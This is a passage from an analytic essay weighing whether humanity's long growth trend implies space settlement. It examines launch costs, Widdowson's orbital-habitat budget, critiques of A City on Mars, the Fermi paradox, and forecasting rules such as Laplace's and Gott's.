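Medicine shows how far such a settlement would be from independence. In 2023, 54 of the 91 drugs with shelf-life records in the space station's medical kit lasted three years at most. Ships can leave for Mars on an efficient route only every 26 months, so one missed delivery leaves a gap of 52 months. A colony would have to make its own drugs or do without many of them, and Turyshev concludes that no one can yet say when an independent settlement will be complete. Stross's numbers are guesses, but he and Salotti differ mostly on whether a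 settlement counts as surviving if it can grow potatoes but can't make antibiotics or computer chips.

### Spaceflight in late 2026

Rockets are the strongest part of the optimists' case. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, after 13 deliberately suborbital flights, as Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX at first announced that it would give up on reaching orbit. On 14 November, after a flight of about 22 and a half hours, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The booster missed its catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Starship is designed so that both stages can be recovered, but SpaceX has not yet recovered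 both from one flight.

The evidence on launch costs is more mixed. *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (Choi, 2026) describes a study that found that costs fell 96 per cent in six decades and could fall by nearly the same percentage by 2040. The past fall averaged about 5 per cent a year, but repeating it by 2040 would require a fall of about 20 per cent a year.

Meanwhile, some customers are paying more. SpaceX's Falcon 9 lists at about $3,175 per kilogram to low orbit, but customers launching small satellites on shared flights pay $7,000 per kilogram, up from $5,000 in 2019, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026). In November Rocket Lab raised the price of its Neutron rocket, which has yet to fly, from $55 million to $70 million. With SpaceX winding down the Falcon 9, its competitors told Russell they want a new way of pricing launches (*The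 Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*, 2026). If demand for launches exceeds the supply of rockets, prices can rise even as costs fall, and the launch company keeps the difference.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a 2025 proposal for data centres in orbit, calculates that a launch price of $200 per kilogram or less is plausible by the mid-2030s. The calculation depends on a large and growing mass of cargo, which the paper describes as unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX also launch big fleets of satellites.

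Few people go up on these rockets. The International Space Station usually has a crew of seven and China's Tiangong station three. Murphy notes that the number of people launched into orbit each year is about half what it was three or four decades ago. NASA plans to test its Artemis III mission in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028. Turyshev thinks supplied outposts on the Moon are plausible within 10 to 20 years and calls a first expedition to Mars in that time an optimistic possibility, but neither would be a settlement.

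### Widdowson's budget

Widdowson's tentative "yes" depends on a budget for keeping 10 million people in orbit by 2040. The calculation goes like this:

1. People used about 150,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year in 2018. Nine billion people using 30 megawatt-hours each would use 270,000 in 2040, an increase of about 120,000.
2. Energy costs about $150 per megawatt-hour and makes up about a quarter of all spending. The extra energy therefore corresponds to about $70 trillion a year of extra output, which is the budget.
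3. A place in an orbital habitat costs $10 million, a hundred times the price of an airliner seat. Ten million places cost $100 trillion, or $5 trillion a year over 20 years.
4. The space station costs $5 billion to $10 billion a year to run, for three to six people. In a large habitat, $5 billion supports 1,000 people. Ten million people then cost $50 trillion a year.

The total is $55 trillion a year, which is within the $70 trillion.

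The result depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which puts the running cost at $5 million per person, about 1/200 of the station's. Widdowson's only justification for this is "efficiency savings". Murphy gives a lower cost for the station, with NASA spending at least $2.8 billion a year on it, or $400 million for each of seven people. Even with Murphy's figures, the result changes quickly as the assumed saving shrinks.

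| Running cost per person per year | Saving on the station's cost | Total cost per year | Share of the $70 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | none | $4,005 trillion | 57 times |
| $40 million | 10-fold | $405 trillion | 5.8 times |
| $20 million | 20-fold | $205 trillion | 2.9 times |
| $6.5 million | 62-fold | $70 trillion | all of it |
| $5 million (Widdowson) | 80-fold | $55 trillion | 79 per cent |

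Cheap rockets alone can't produce the saving. Transport accounts for $1.7 billion of NASA's $2.8 billion, so even free transport would leave a cost of about $157 million per person. The rest of the saving has to come from scale, with 1,000 people sharing the mission control and engineering that now serve seven.

Turyshev's worked case gives a rough check on whether scale could do it. A settlement of 1,000 people that grows by 1 per cent a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident each year. Lifting that much into low orbit costs $5.7 million at the Falcon 9's list price, which is more than Widdowson's whole running budget of $5 million. At $200 per kilogram, it costs $360,000. The settlement must also buy the equipment. An Airbus A380, which Widdowson uses as a benchmark, lists at about $446 million and weighs some 277 tonnes empty, or $1,600 per kilogram.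 Equipment at that price would add $2.9 million, and the budget would just about hold. At $10,000 per kilogram, which is cheap for spacecraft, the equipment would add $18 million, far more than the budget allows.

So Widdowson's figure isn't absurd, but it requires both the launch price that optimists expect in the 2030s and factories that build life-support machinery as cheaply as airliners. Neither is likely by 2040. The budget also assumes that the world would give up four-fifths of a generation's economic growth to put one person in 900 into orbit. Widdowson assumes that if people can afford the project, they will carry it out.

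The capability version needs far fewer people. At the station's present cost per person, a thousand settlers would cost $400 billion a year, or half a per cent of the $80 trillion world product that Widdowson starts from. If the cost fell 20-fold, they would cost $20 billion a year, somewhat less than NASA's budget. Some governments and a few very rich individuals could pay that for years.

### A City on Mars and its critics

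The best-known recent case against hurrying is *A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. They began as enthusiasts for space settlement and changed their minds. They mainly object that advocates have concentrated on rockets and neglected the things that would decide whether settlers survive, such as pregnancy, childhood, closed ecosystems and the law. They recommend decades of research on these problems, followed by settlement in large numbers.

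They also argue against the usual reasons for settling space. Just to keep the world's population from growing, about 220,000 people would have to leave Earth every day. They write that the present age is "simply not golden enough" to produce an independent economy on Mars.

In *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, written for the National Space Society, Skran (2024) answers the book chapter by chapter. He argues that some 500,000 people are in the air in aeroplanes at any moment, so launching 220,000 a day isn't unreasonable. The comparison is poor, because that would take 2,200 launches a day even with 100 people on each spacecraft, and settlers, unlike airline passengers, would need air supplied for the rest of their lives. Skran's wider case doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because he expects population growth to stop and heavy industry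 to leave Earth long before many people do.

Skran's better argument is about timing. Civilisation may be able to reach space only for a limited time before a war, a disaster or a loss of interest ends the chance, and nobody knows how long that time is. If it is very short, settlement will fail whatever people do. If it is very long, slow progress will be enough. Effort now makes the difference only if the time is somewhere in between, so Skran would push as hard as possible. He adds that technologies don't develop themselves, so waiting for them is futile.

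Skran's argument for pushing space settlement leaves out costs and alternatives. Turyshev gives a way to include them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth is 1 per cent over the next century, spread evenly. If an independent settlement exists after 30 years and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving such a catastrophe, it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.63 percentage points (1 per cent × 0.7 × 0.9). Spending the same money on bunkers, food stores or asteroid defence might do as much, and sooner.

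Skran and the Weinersmiths disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Skran says that construction of a truly independent settlement may not start for 100 years, and that a self-sustaining civilisation in space will need centuries. The Weinersmiths would probably not object to those dates. They disagree with Skran about whether to launch people while the research continues. On reproduction, the Weinersmiths have the better case, because we would learn more from studying animals in an orbiting centrifuge than from another visit to space by adults.

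### Would anyone pay?

Stross thought the lack of a motive was as serious an obstacle as engineering. He told Beckstead that any return from settling other stars would be so distant and uncertain that no investor would finance it. Beckstead reported that Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, expected strong economic incentives for settlement to appear eventually.

The economics of settling the solar system are less bleak but no clearer. Skran thinks people will settle space because most of the resources are there. Turyshev is more careful, arguing that a town in space needs customers outside the space programme and that plentiful metal isn't enough to make a business. Lower launch prices make an outpost more affordable, but they may also keep it from becoming independent, because residents have less reason to build their own factories if freight from Earth is cheap.

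People also go to places for reasons that have nothing to do with profit. The L5 Society, which campaigned for Gerard O'Neill's space colonies, had over 10,000 members when it merged with another group. Beckstead argued that in a world with such varied motives, it may not be hard to find somebody who wants to try. Murphy quotes Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, as saying that nothing less than settling the solar system could justify the difficulty of human spaceflight. Murphy takes this as an admission that human spaceflight depends on a fantasy, but it also shows that the people who run space agencies sometimes want settlement.

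The cost of settling space could seem smaller over a very long period. Shulman imagined that technology froze at roughly its present level and asked how much research the world could still do. If every country were as rich as Sweden and spent as large a share of its income on research, world research spending would rise nearly eightfold from its 2009 level. Better farming everywhere and a vegetarian diet might feed eight times as many people. Embryo selection and better upbringing might double what each person produces. Together, these changes could increase research more than a hundredfold, and Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years. Anyone who says that people will never settle space, even in a million years, has to explain why all that research would fail.

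The estimate rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that humans will never settle space, but it is much less useful for judging whether they will do so soon. Shulman assumed that the population would keep growing until food ran short, but it is about to start shrinking. If it fell to 4.2 billion, the figure for 2300 in demographers' central scenario, raising everyone to Swedish incomes would multiply research by between four and five, rather than by a hundred.

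### Is one determined minority enough?

Most people don't want to live on Mars, but on one view this hardly matters. If one person in 10,000 wanted to go, that would be 800,000 people. The argument is about selection, like the one about the Amish. Groups that expand come to outnumber those that don't, whatever the average person wants, so people who leave and have children who also leave will come to outnumber those who stay. A thousand settlers growing by 1 per cent a year would have eight billion descendants in about 1,600 years, if nothing stopped them.

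On this argument, settlement also has many chances to succeed. If a hundred groups try over the centuries and each has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent.

But that sum assumes that the groups fail independently and that each can act without the others' consent. Polynesian voyagers could cut down their own trees, build a canoe and leave, but a group bound for Mars needs a launch site, a licence, and parts from an industry that employs millions of people who would stay on Earth. If that industry declines or a government closes the launch sites, all the groups fail at once.

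Opponents may well have reasons to stop space settlement. Stross suggested to Beckstead that people who regard nature as sacred might block it even if an optimistic minority could afford it. Engines powerful enough to reach the stars would also make formidable weapons. In *Dark Skies* (2021), as Skran describes it, the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that settlers would split into hostile species and fight a war of extinction. Skran finds this unlikely, but he says that if SpaceX can't get permission to fly Starship, there is little chance that regulators will allow any later large project. The ban on mining in Antarctica shows that governments can agree on such limits.

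To prevent settlement, a ban would have to hold everywhere for a very long time, and few bans do. So the selection argument seems right over many thousands of years, if small groups can eventually settle space with their own resources. Nothing in present technology suggests that this is near.

In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) defends advocates who say that "we" will settle space against critics who ask which humans they mean. He replies that all humans belong to one species, and that one should ask whether a refuge works before asking who gets a place. That order is reasonable for planning a refuge, but the forecast that "humans will settle space" could come true even if only a few thousand people took part and billions did not.

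### Robots and digital minds

Machines would avoid most of the obstacles on Beckstead's list. Robots don't need gravity, air or an upbringing, and they could switch themselves off during a long voyage. Beckstead thought the hardest step was building a civilisation on arrival, and that machines able to do all human work could probably manage it. Even Stross agreed that people would probably reach the stars if such machines existed, though he was less sure that the machines ever would exist.

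Robots could help human settlers a great deal by building, shielding and stocking habitats before anyone arrives. A colony made up only of machines might count as humans settling space if the machines ran copies of human minds, but nobody knows how to make these copies, and Turyshev classes such transfers of identity as speculative. Skran worries that people might instead find virtual worlds on Earth so satisfying that nobody bothers to leave.

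### The silent sky

Other species may have faced this choice too. Settlers advancing at only 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its age. If capable civilisations usually expand, an older one could have filled the galaxy already, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat, which Dyson had proposed as a sign of advanced technology. They found none in which a civilisation seemed to be using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

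How much this silence counts against expansion depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose that N others arose in our galaxy long ago, and that each had a chance p of expanding visibly. The chance that we would see nothing is

(1 − p)^N

If there were ten other civilisations and each had an even chance of expanding, the chance that none had done so would be about 1 in 1,000, so silence would be strong evidence that civilisations rarely expand. If each had only a 1 per cent chance, the chance of silence would be about 90 per cent. If there were no others, we would see an empty sky however likely civilisations were to expand, and we could infer nothing from it about what humans will do. Nobody knows how many others there are. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that an honest account of the uncertainties leaves a substantial chance that humans are alone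 in the observable universe.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum offered another explanation in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). The paradox is the contrast between how easily life might fill the galaxy and how empty it looks. They suggest that rapid growth doesn't last on any planet. Civilisations that pursue it use up their resources and collapse, while those that survive grow slowly or not at all, so none has reached us. If they are right, the galaxy's apparent emptiness is evidence against the pressure version, because it would mean that growth usually ends on the home planet. The weakness of their explanation is that it has to hold for nearly every civilisation, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. This is the selection argument again.

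Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that expanding civilisations exist but are very far apart. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if life can arise around them, most civilisations should appear long after today, and humans seem strangely early. Their explanation is that expanding civilisations will have taken most of space before then, leaving nowhere for later ones to evolve. We don't see these civilisations because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so their light reaches us only shortly before they do. In the fitted model, they already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and humans could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

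The model also implies that if even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations go on to expand. Either ours is the only civilisation there has been here, in which case the galaxy's silence is no warning, or almost no civilisation like ours expands. The model can't show which is true, because it rests on one observation, the date at which humans appeared, and on the assumption that this date is typical.

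The NASA scientist and science-fiction writer Geoffrey Landis was more cautious in his interview with Beckstead, saying that the silence is a reason to suspect some obstacle nobody has thought of. That obstacle could be to travel between stars. No telescope on Earth could detect a civilisation with a few million people on a neighbouring planet, so the silence gives some reason to doubt Tinsley's settled galaxy but hardly any to doubt a town on Mars.

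## How much a long trend reveals about the distant future

Humans have been growing since the Neolithic, and simple rules can turn the length of a trend into a probability that it will continue. Because these rules use only the trend itself, they show how much the 12,000-year record can support if we ignore everything else we know about birth rates, energy and rockets.

### Laplace's rule of succession

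The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published his rule in 1774. If n trials have all turned out the same way, he put the probability that the next one will too at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before the first trial. This is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022, *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*).

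If each millennium counts as a trial, and world population rose in all twelve since farming began, as the usual estimates suggest, then the chance of growth in the next millennium is 13/14, or 93 per cent. The chance of growth in every one of the next twelve millennia is 13/14 × 14/15 × … × 24/25, which simplifies to 13/25, or 52 per cent.

The answer depends on how we slice time. If the whole 12,000 years is one trial, the chance that the next 12,000 will go the same way is 2/3. If we count centuries, it is 121/241, or just over 50 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil remove this oddity with a formula for a run of T years lasting another t years:

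1/(1 + t/T)

It gives 92 per cent for the next millennium and exactly 50 per cent for the next twelve.

Counting by century also adds a probable failure to the record, because world population probably fell in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck. With one failure in 120 centuries, Laplace's method halves the chance of growth in every one of the next 120 centuries to 25 per cent. But people could still settle space after a century of decline, so the argument doesn't need growth in every century.

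A more serious problem is that the rule leaves out what we know about causes. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, counting 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes his warning that the probability of another sunrise would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance, which wrongly makes the old man seem safer.

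Population growth is more like the old man's survival than the sunrise, because population will probably peak this century. A 93 per cent chance that it keeps growing through the next millennium is therefore far too high. No such peak is forecast for technology or output, but the rule gives no reason to treat them differently from population.

Laplace's rule also gives zero probability that a run will last forever, however long it has already lasted. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought this unreasonable. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes how he changed the starting assumption so that "always" could have a positive probability. If "always" starts with an even chance, twelve millennia of growth raise it to 13/14. The same record therefore gives endless growth a probability of zero or 93 per cent, depending on the starting assumption. Haldane's assumption suits possible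 laws of nature, but physics rules out endless growth in energy use, so Laplace's zero is right in that case.

### Gott's rule

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* describes his reasoning. Nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall had between two years and eight months left (if three-quarters of its life had passed) and 24 years left (if a quarter had). It came down 20 years later, within that range.

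Gott later used the middle 95 per cent of a thing's total life instead of the middle half. At the beginning of that stretch, 1/40 of the total life has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. For 12,000 years of growth, this gives a 95 per cent range of about 300 to 470,000 more years. Something that has lasted T years has a 1/(1 + t/T) chance of lasting another t years, the same as in Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

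The range is wide, and it also depends on what we count as having lasted.

| What has lasted | Age in years | 95% range for the years left | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since farming began | 12,000 | 300 to 470,000 | 92% |
| Fast growth since about 1700 | 326 | 8 to 13,000 | 25% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 7,700 to 12 million | 99.7% |
| Human spaceflight | 65 | 1.7 to 2,500 | 6% |

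A forecast's reference class is the set of past cases or the period it is based on. Gott's rule doesn't specify which to choose. Writers who expect a full planet or cheap rockets rely on the fast growth since 1700, so the row for that period seems the fairest for them. Using it instead of the full 12,000 years lowers the chance that growth will last another millennium from 92 per cent to 25.

The range also depends on whether we measure time in years or births. About 100 billion people have ever been born, so counting births gives a range of 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion more births, or roughly 20 years to 30,000 years at today's 130 million births a year.

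Gott did not think the rule implied that humans would expand into space. In the abstract of *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he wrote that humans are unlikely to colonise the galaxy. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he gave an even chance that they will never colonise another planet. Everyone so far has been born on the first planet to have humans, and there is an even chance that it falls in the first half of the list of planets humans will ever inhabit, which would require at least two planets. Human spaceflight was then 45 years old, so it had an even chance of lasting another 45. He urged people to found a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time.

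### The dogs Gott wouldn't bet on

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott's argument fails as soon as we know how old something is. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Before we look, we have some idea of how long things of this kind last in total.
2. Learning that this one has reached a certain age rules out every shorter total.
3. It tells us nothing else, so the chances of the longer totals keep their old proportions.

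The forecast therefore comes entirely from what we believed in step 1. It matches Gott's rule only if the probability of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T², that is, if we know of no natural timescale.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had doubled its age.

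Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition and that his range should hold for about 95 per cent of the whole group. He also had a better test, in which the rule gave a correct range for 94.55 per cent of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, with one case undecided. Caves accepts that the rule works for a group chosen without regard to age. He objects to using it on a single case whose age we know, and the growth of human civilisation is such a case.

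Gott and Caves disagree less than their dispute suggests. Gott prefers to forecast from the lifetimes of similar things when those are known, and Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a timescale. But human growth has identifiable timescales. Birth rates fall over a few generations, and energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would overheat the planet within a few centuries.

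Gott also says he wouldn't use the rule at a wedding, because guests come to see a marriage begin and so don't observe it at a random moment. The growth argument has a similar problem. People chart 12,000 years of growth because the last few centuries have been extraordinary, so they are hardly observing it at a random moment either.

### One history, told by its survivors

Even a better rule would rest on little evidence. Each of the twelve millennia began with the people, crops and tools that the previous one left behind, so they aren't independent trials. The nearest thing to a repeated experiment is Kremer's set of regions cut off by rising seas, and only one of those, the Old World, industrialised by itself. Other planets might have supplied more cases, but we have detected no civilisations on them.

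The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and conditions change, as Farnam Street notes in summarising the point. For most of the 12,000 years, better technology fed more children, but it no longer does.

Conditions have changed several times already. Yakovenko's four stages of population growth imply three breaks since 10,000 BCE. Sevilla and Erdil have a version of their formula for events that have happened S times in T years. The chance of none in the next t years is

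(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

With three breaks in 12,000 years, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of no further break in the next 1,000 years, but only a 1 in 16 chance of none in the next 12,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that breaks occur at a steady rate, and two of the three came in the past 350 years. A break could also speed growth up, as the one around 1700 did. But on these figures, the present pattern of growth is unlikely to last another 12,000 years.

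People can also study this record only because it did not end in extinction. If farming began on 1,000 planets, each with a 68 per cent chance of getting through any given millennium without extinction, about ten would still have inhabitants after twelve millennia. Statisticians on all ten would see twelve millennia of survival and use Laplace's rule to calculate a 93 per cent chance of surviving the next, although the real chance would still be 68 per cent.

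This bias probably matters less for humans than the example suggests. Newberry cites a 2019 study in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 14,000 a year and found that observer bias was unlikely to distort the estimate severely. People could also still study their past if their society stopped growing but didn't die out, so the bias affects evidence about human survival more than evidence about population growth.

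The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to the physicist Brandon Carter, uses our place in the order of human births to forecast how many people will ever live. If 10²⁷ people will eventually live, as in Newberry's settled solar system, it is extraordinary that we are among the first 100 billion. If we treat births as Gott treated years, the chance of so large a total is about 1 in 10¹⁶. One reply is that a larger total also makes any particular person more likely to exist, which exactly cancels the effect. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Newberry adds that the argument is at most a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence, and that seems right.

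### How quickly forecasts go bad

People have a poor record of predicting even the next few decades. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years, though he notes that they stayed above it. Another study concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Tarsney knows of no checkable collection of forecasts more than a century ahead. Von Foerster's hyperbola fitted the past very well but was wrong by a factor of more than three within 60 years.

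Astronomers can predict how the Sun will brighten hundreds of millions of years ahead because they understand the cause and nobody's choices affect it. Whether people settle space depends on choices people have not yet made and on discoveries nobody can describe in advance.

Tarsney, a philosopher, uses a simple formula for how long the effects of an action last. Suppose that events that would wipe them out happen at an average rate of r a year. The chance that none has happened after t years is

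e^(−rt)

The same calculation works for a trend, if upsets that would end it come at a steady rate.

| Average time between upsets | Trend survives 100 years | Trend survives 1,000 years | Trend survives 12,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 0.005% | practically never |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 30% |
| 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Tarsney uses the formula to compare spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. If humans settle the stars, preventing extinction does more good as long as upsets come less often than about once in 7,400 years. If humans stay on Earth, upsets must come less often than about once in 80 million years. These thresholds come from deliberately cautious figures, and Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty strengthens the case for preventing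 extinction. Still, the result can depend heavily on space settlement, which Tarsney's model assumes. He calls it "a good bet at the moment" but admits that guesses about what people will want in the far future are speculative.

### Is the present moment special?

Widdowson argues that people who expect growth to end suffer from "chronocentrism", the belief that the present is a culmination when it is really an ordinary point in a long story. His examples are early Christians, who thought that judgement day was near, and physicists, who thought their subject was almost complete shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. He suggests that modern worries about using up the planet's resources may one day look as misplaced as it would have been for the Romans to cut back their industry to save firewood for us.

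Widdowson's examples are a good reason not to trust a feeling that history is over. But the case for a slowdown rests on birth counts, and the growth rate of the late 1960s was unprecedented, so the recent past is unusual. The list also leaves out people who were right to fear that their society was ending, such as any Greenland Norse who worried about the shortage of ships.

Gott also assumes that our moment is nothing special, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If humans were going to fill the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lived would live after that happened, and we would be among the very first people. By that reasoning, our time would be extremely unusual. So the assumption that our time is ordinary can't show that growth will lead humans to settle space.

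### Does everything possible eventually happen?

Some advocates don't rely on the trend. The unnamed astrophysicist who debated Murphy on Do the Math instead invokes the Principle of Plenitude, the claim that everything possible will happen, and traces it to Democritus and Aristotle. The astrophysicist thinks it is extreme hubris to say that something physics allows will not happen in 10¹⁰⁰ years.

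Murphy uses digital photographs to show that there is far too little time for every possibility to occur. A digital picture of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 21.7 million different forms. Stars will shine for perhaps 10¹⁴ years, and a machine that made a new picture every nanosecond for that long would produce only about 3 × 10³⁰.

The astrophysicist then appealed to an infinitely old collection of universes, in which a number like 10¹⁵⁵ is as negligible as 1. That can't support the forecast, because events in another universe don't help people from Earth reach Mars.

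Murphy wins the argument about the principle, but the pictures are a poor guide to the chances of settlement. Nobody is trying to produce one particular random picture, whereas some people are trying to settle space. A better model is a race. Suppose that in each century there is a chance s that people found a lasting settlement, and a chance e that they lose the ability to do so for good. If both chances stay constant, the probability that settlement comes first is

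s/(s + e)

If settlement and permanent loss each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given period, settlement comes first in half of cases. If the chance of settlement stays the same but the chance of permanent loss is 1 in 100, settlement comes first in only 9 per cent of cases. If the chance of permanent loss is 1 in 100,000, that rises to 99 per cent. The argument that humans will settle space "given enough time" is therefore good only to the extent that humanity is safe in the meantime.

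### Would industry come back after a collapse?

The race depends on whether a collapse would be permanent. Baum and colleagues give this more thought than most writers on space. They doubt that the status quo will last because the Sun is brightening, mass extinctions have happened before, and farming and industry have already changed the world greatly. They also suspect that people overestimate how long the present world will last because they live in it.

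Some researchers think survivors of a catastrophe would probably farm again. Seeds, books and the memory of farming would help, though the climate might delay them. Modern humans have lived through about three warm periods between ice ages and took up farming in only one, so a climate stable enough for farming may be rare. Greenhouse gases could make the present warm period last 30,000 to 500,000 years, but the world would be hotter than it was when farming began.

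Industry would be harder to rebuild. In their rough estimate, a farming society that had lost industry would have about an even chance of ever rebuilding it. Industry began only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome had learning and wide trade but did not industrialise on their own. Historians have attributed Britain's lead to its expensive labour and cheap coal, or to its scientific culture, and survivors might have none of these. People have also already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But rivers would still turn turbines, ruined cities would hold plenty of refined metal, and survivors would know that industry was possible.

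Baum and colleagues tentatively expect each rebuilt civilisation to be smaller than the last. They stress that one case can prove little, and the same caution applies to the claim that industry was bound to follow farming within a few thousand years.

Their sketch can supply a value for e. If the chance of a collapse is 1 per cent each century and half of collapses are permanent, e is 0.5 per cent. With s still at 1 in 1,000, settlement comes before a permanent collapse about 17 per cent of the time.

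### What Newberry's weaker claim rests on

Newberry makes a much more modest claim, that it would be overconfident to give settlement of the solar system a negligible probability. Anyone who says it will never be feasible needs strong evidence that it will remain infeasible for centuries and millennia. On settlement of the galaxy, Newberry cites the two Voyager probes, which have already left the solar system with weaker engines than people could build today.

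Newberry gives no personal probabilities and invites readers to enter their own in a model. The only worked example is for "an extremely conservative reader", who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that humans will settle the solar system and no chance that they will settle anything beyond it. That reader also expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital people, and the model still gives about 10²⁸ future lives. Newberry chose the 1 in 10,000 figure to test the conclusion, so it isn't an estimate of how likely settlement is.

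The argument hardly depends on population growth. It rests on the probes, the plans and the lack of a physical barrier, and these reasons would still apply if world population had been flat for 12,000 years. For a future on Earth, Newberry even assumes that population stays at about 11 billion.

By Bayes's rule, the long trend could raise the odds of settling space only a little. The rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by how much more likely that evidence is if people will settle space than if they won't. A species would have a long record of growth by the time it built rockets whether it was going to settle Mars or peak, shrink and stay at home. Even if the record were twice as likely for a species that will settle Mars, the sceptic's odds of 1 in 10,000 would rise only to 2 in 10,000.

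### A chain of probabilities, for illustration

The growth argument needs all four of its premises, so its strength is the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier premises are true. The numbers below are only an illustration, for the capability version over the next thousand years. The last column shows how the result changes when one premise varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

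| Premise | Middle value | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, energy use and technology have grown greatly | 99% | 98–100% | 14.7–15% |
| Growth lasts until some group could pay for a settlement | 50% | 10–90% | 3–27% |
| People can live and raise children off Earth without supplies from home | 60% | 30–90% | 7–22% |
| Some group goes, nobody stops it, and the settlement lasts | 50% | 20–80% | 6–24% |

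Multiplying the middle values gives about 15 per cent. The result depends most on whether growth persists, which can change it by a factor of nine. The range for this premise is the widest because technology could level off at about twice its present level if the population shrinks and ideas keep getting harder to find, or grow enormously if machines take over research. The 12,000-year record bears most directly on the first premise, which hardly affects the result because almost nobody doubts it.

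Someone who thinks that children can't develop normally in Martian gravity and that spinning habitats are impractical would give the third premise a probability close to zero, which would bring the product close to zero too. The chain also leaves out slower routes. A society whose growth had stopped could still work on settlement for a very long time, as Shulman imagined. If such a society had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within the thousand years, this route would add about 2.5 percentage points.

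For the pressure version, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that population or energy use grows until Earth is full. If that happens, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people or industry can move to space fast enough to help, and then a 20 per cent chance that people go themselves instead of sending machines. The chance of settlement by this route is then about 1 in 1,000. Even if the chance of a full Earth were 50 per cent, it would be only 1 in 100.
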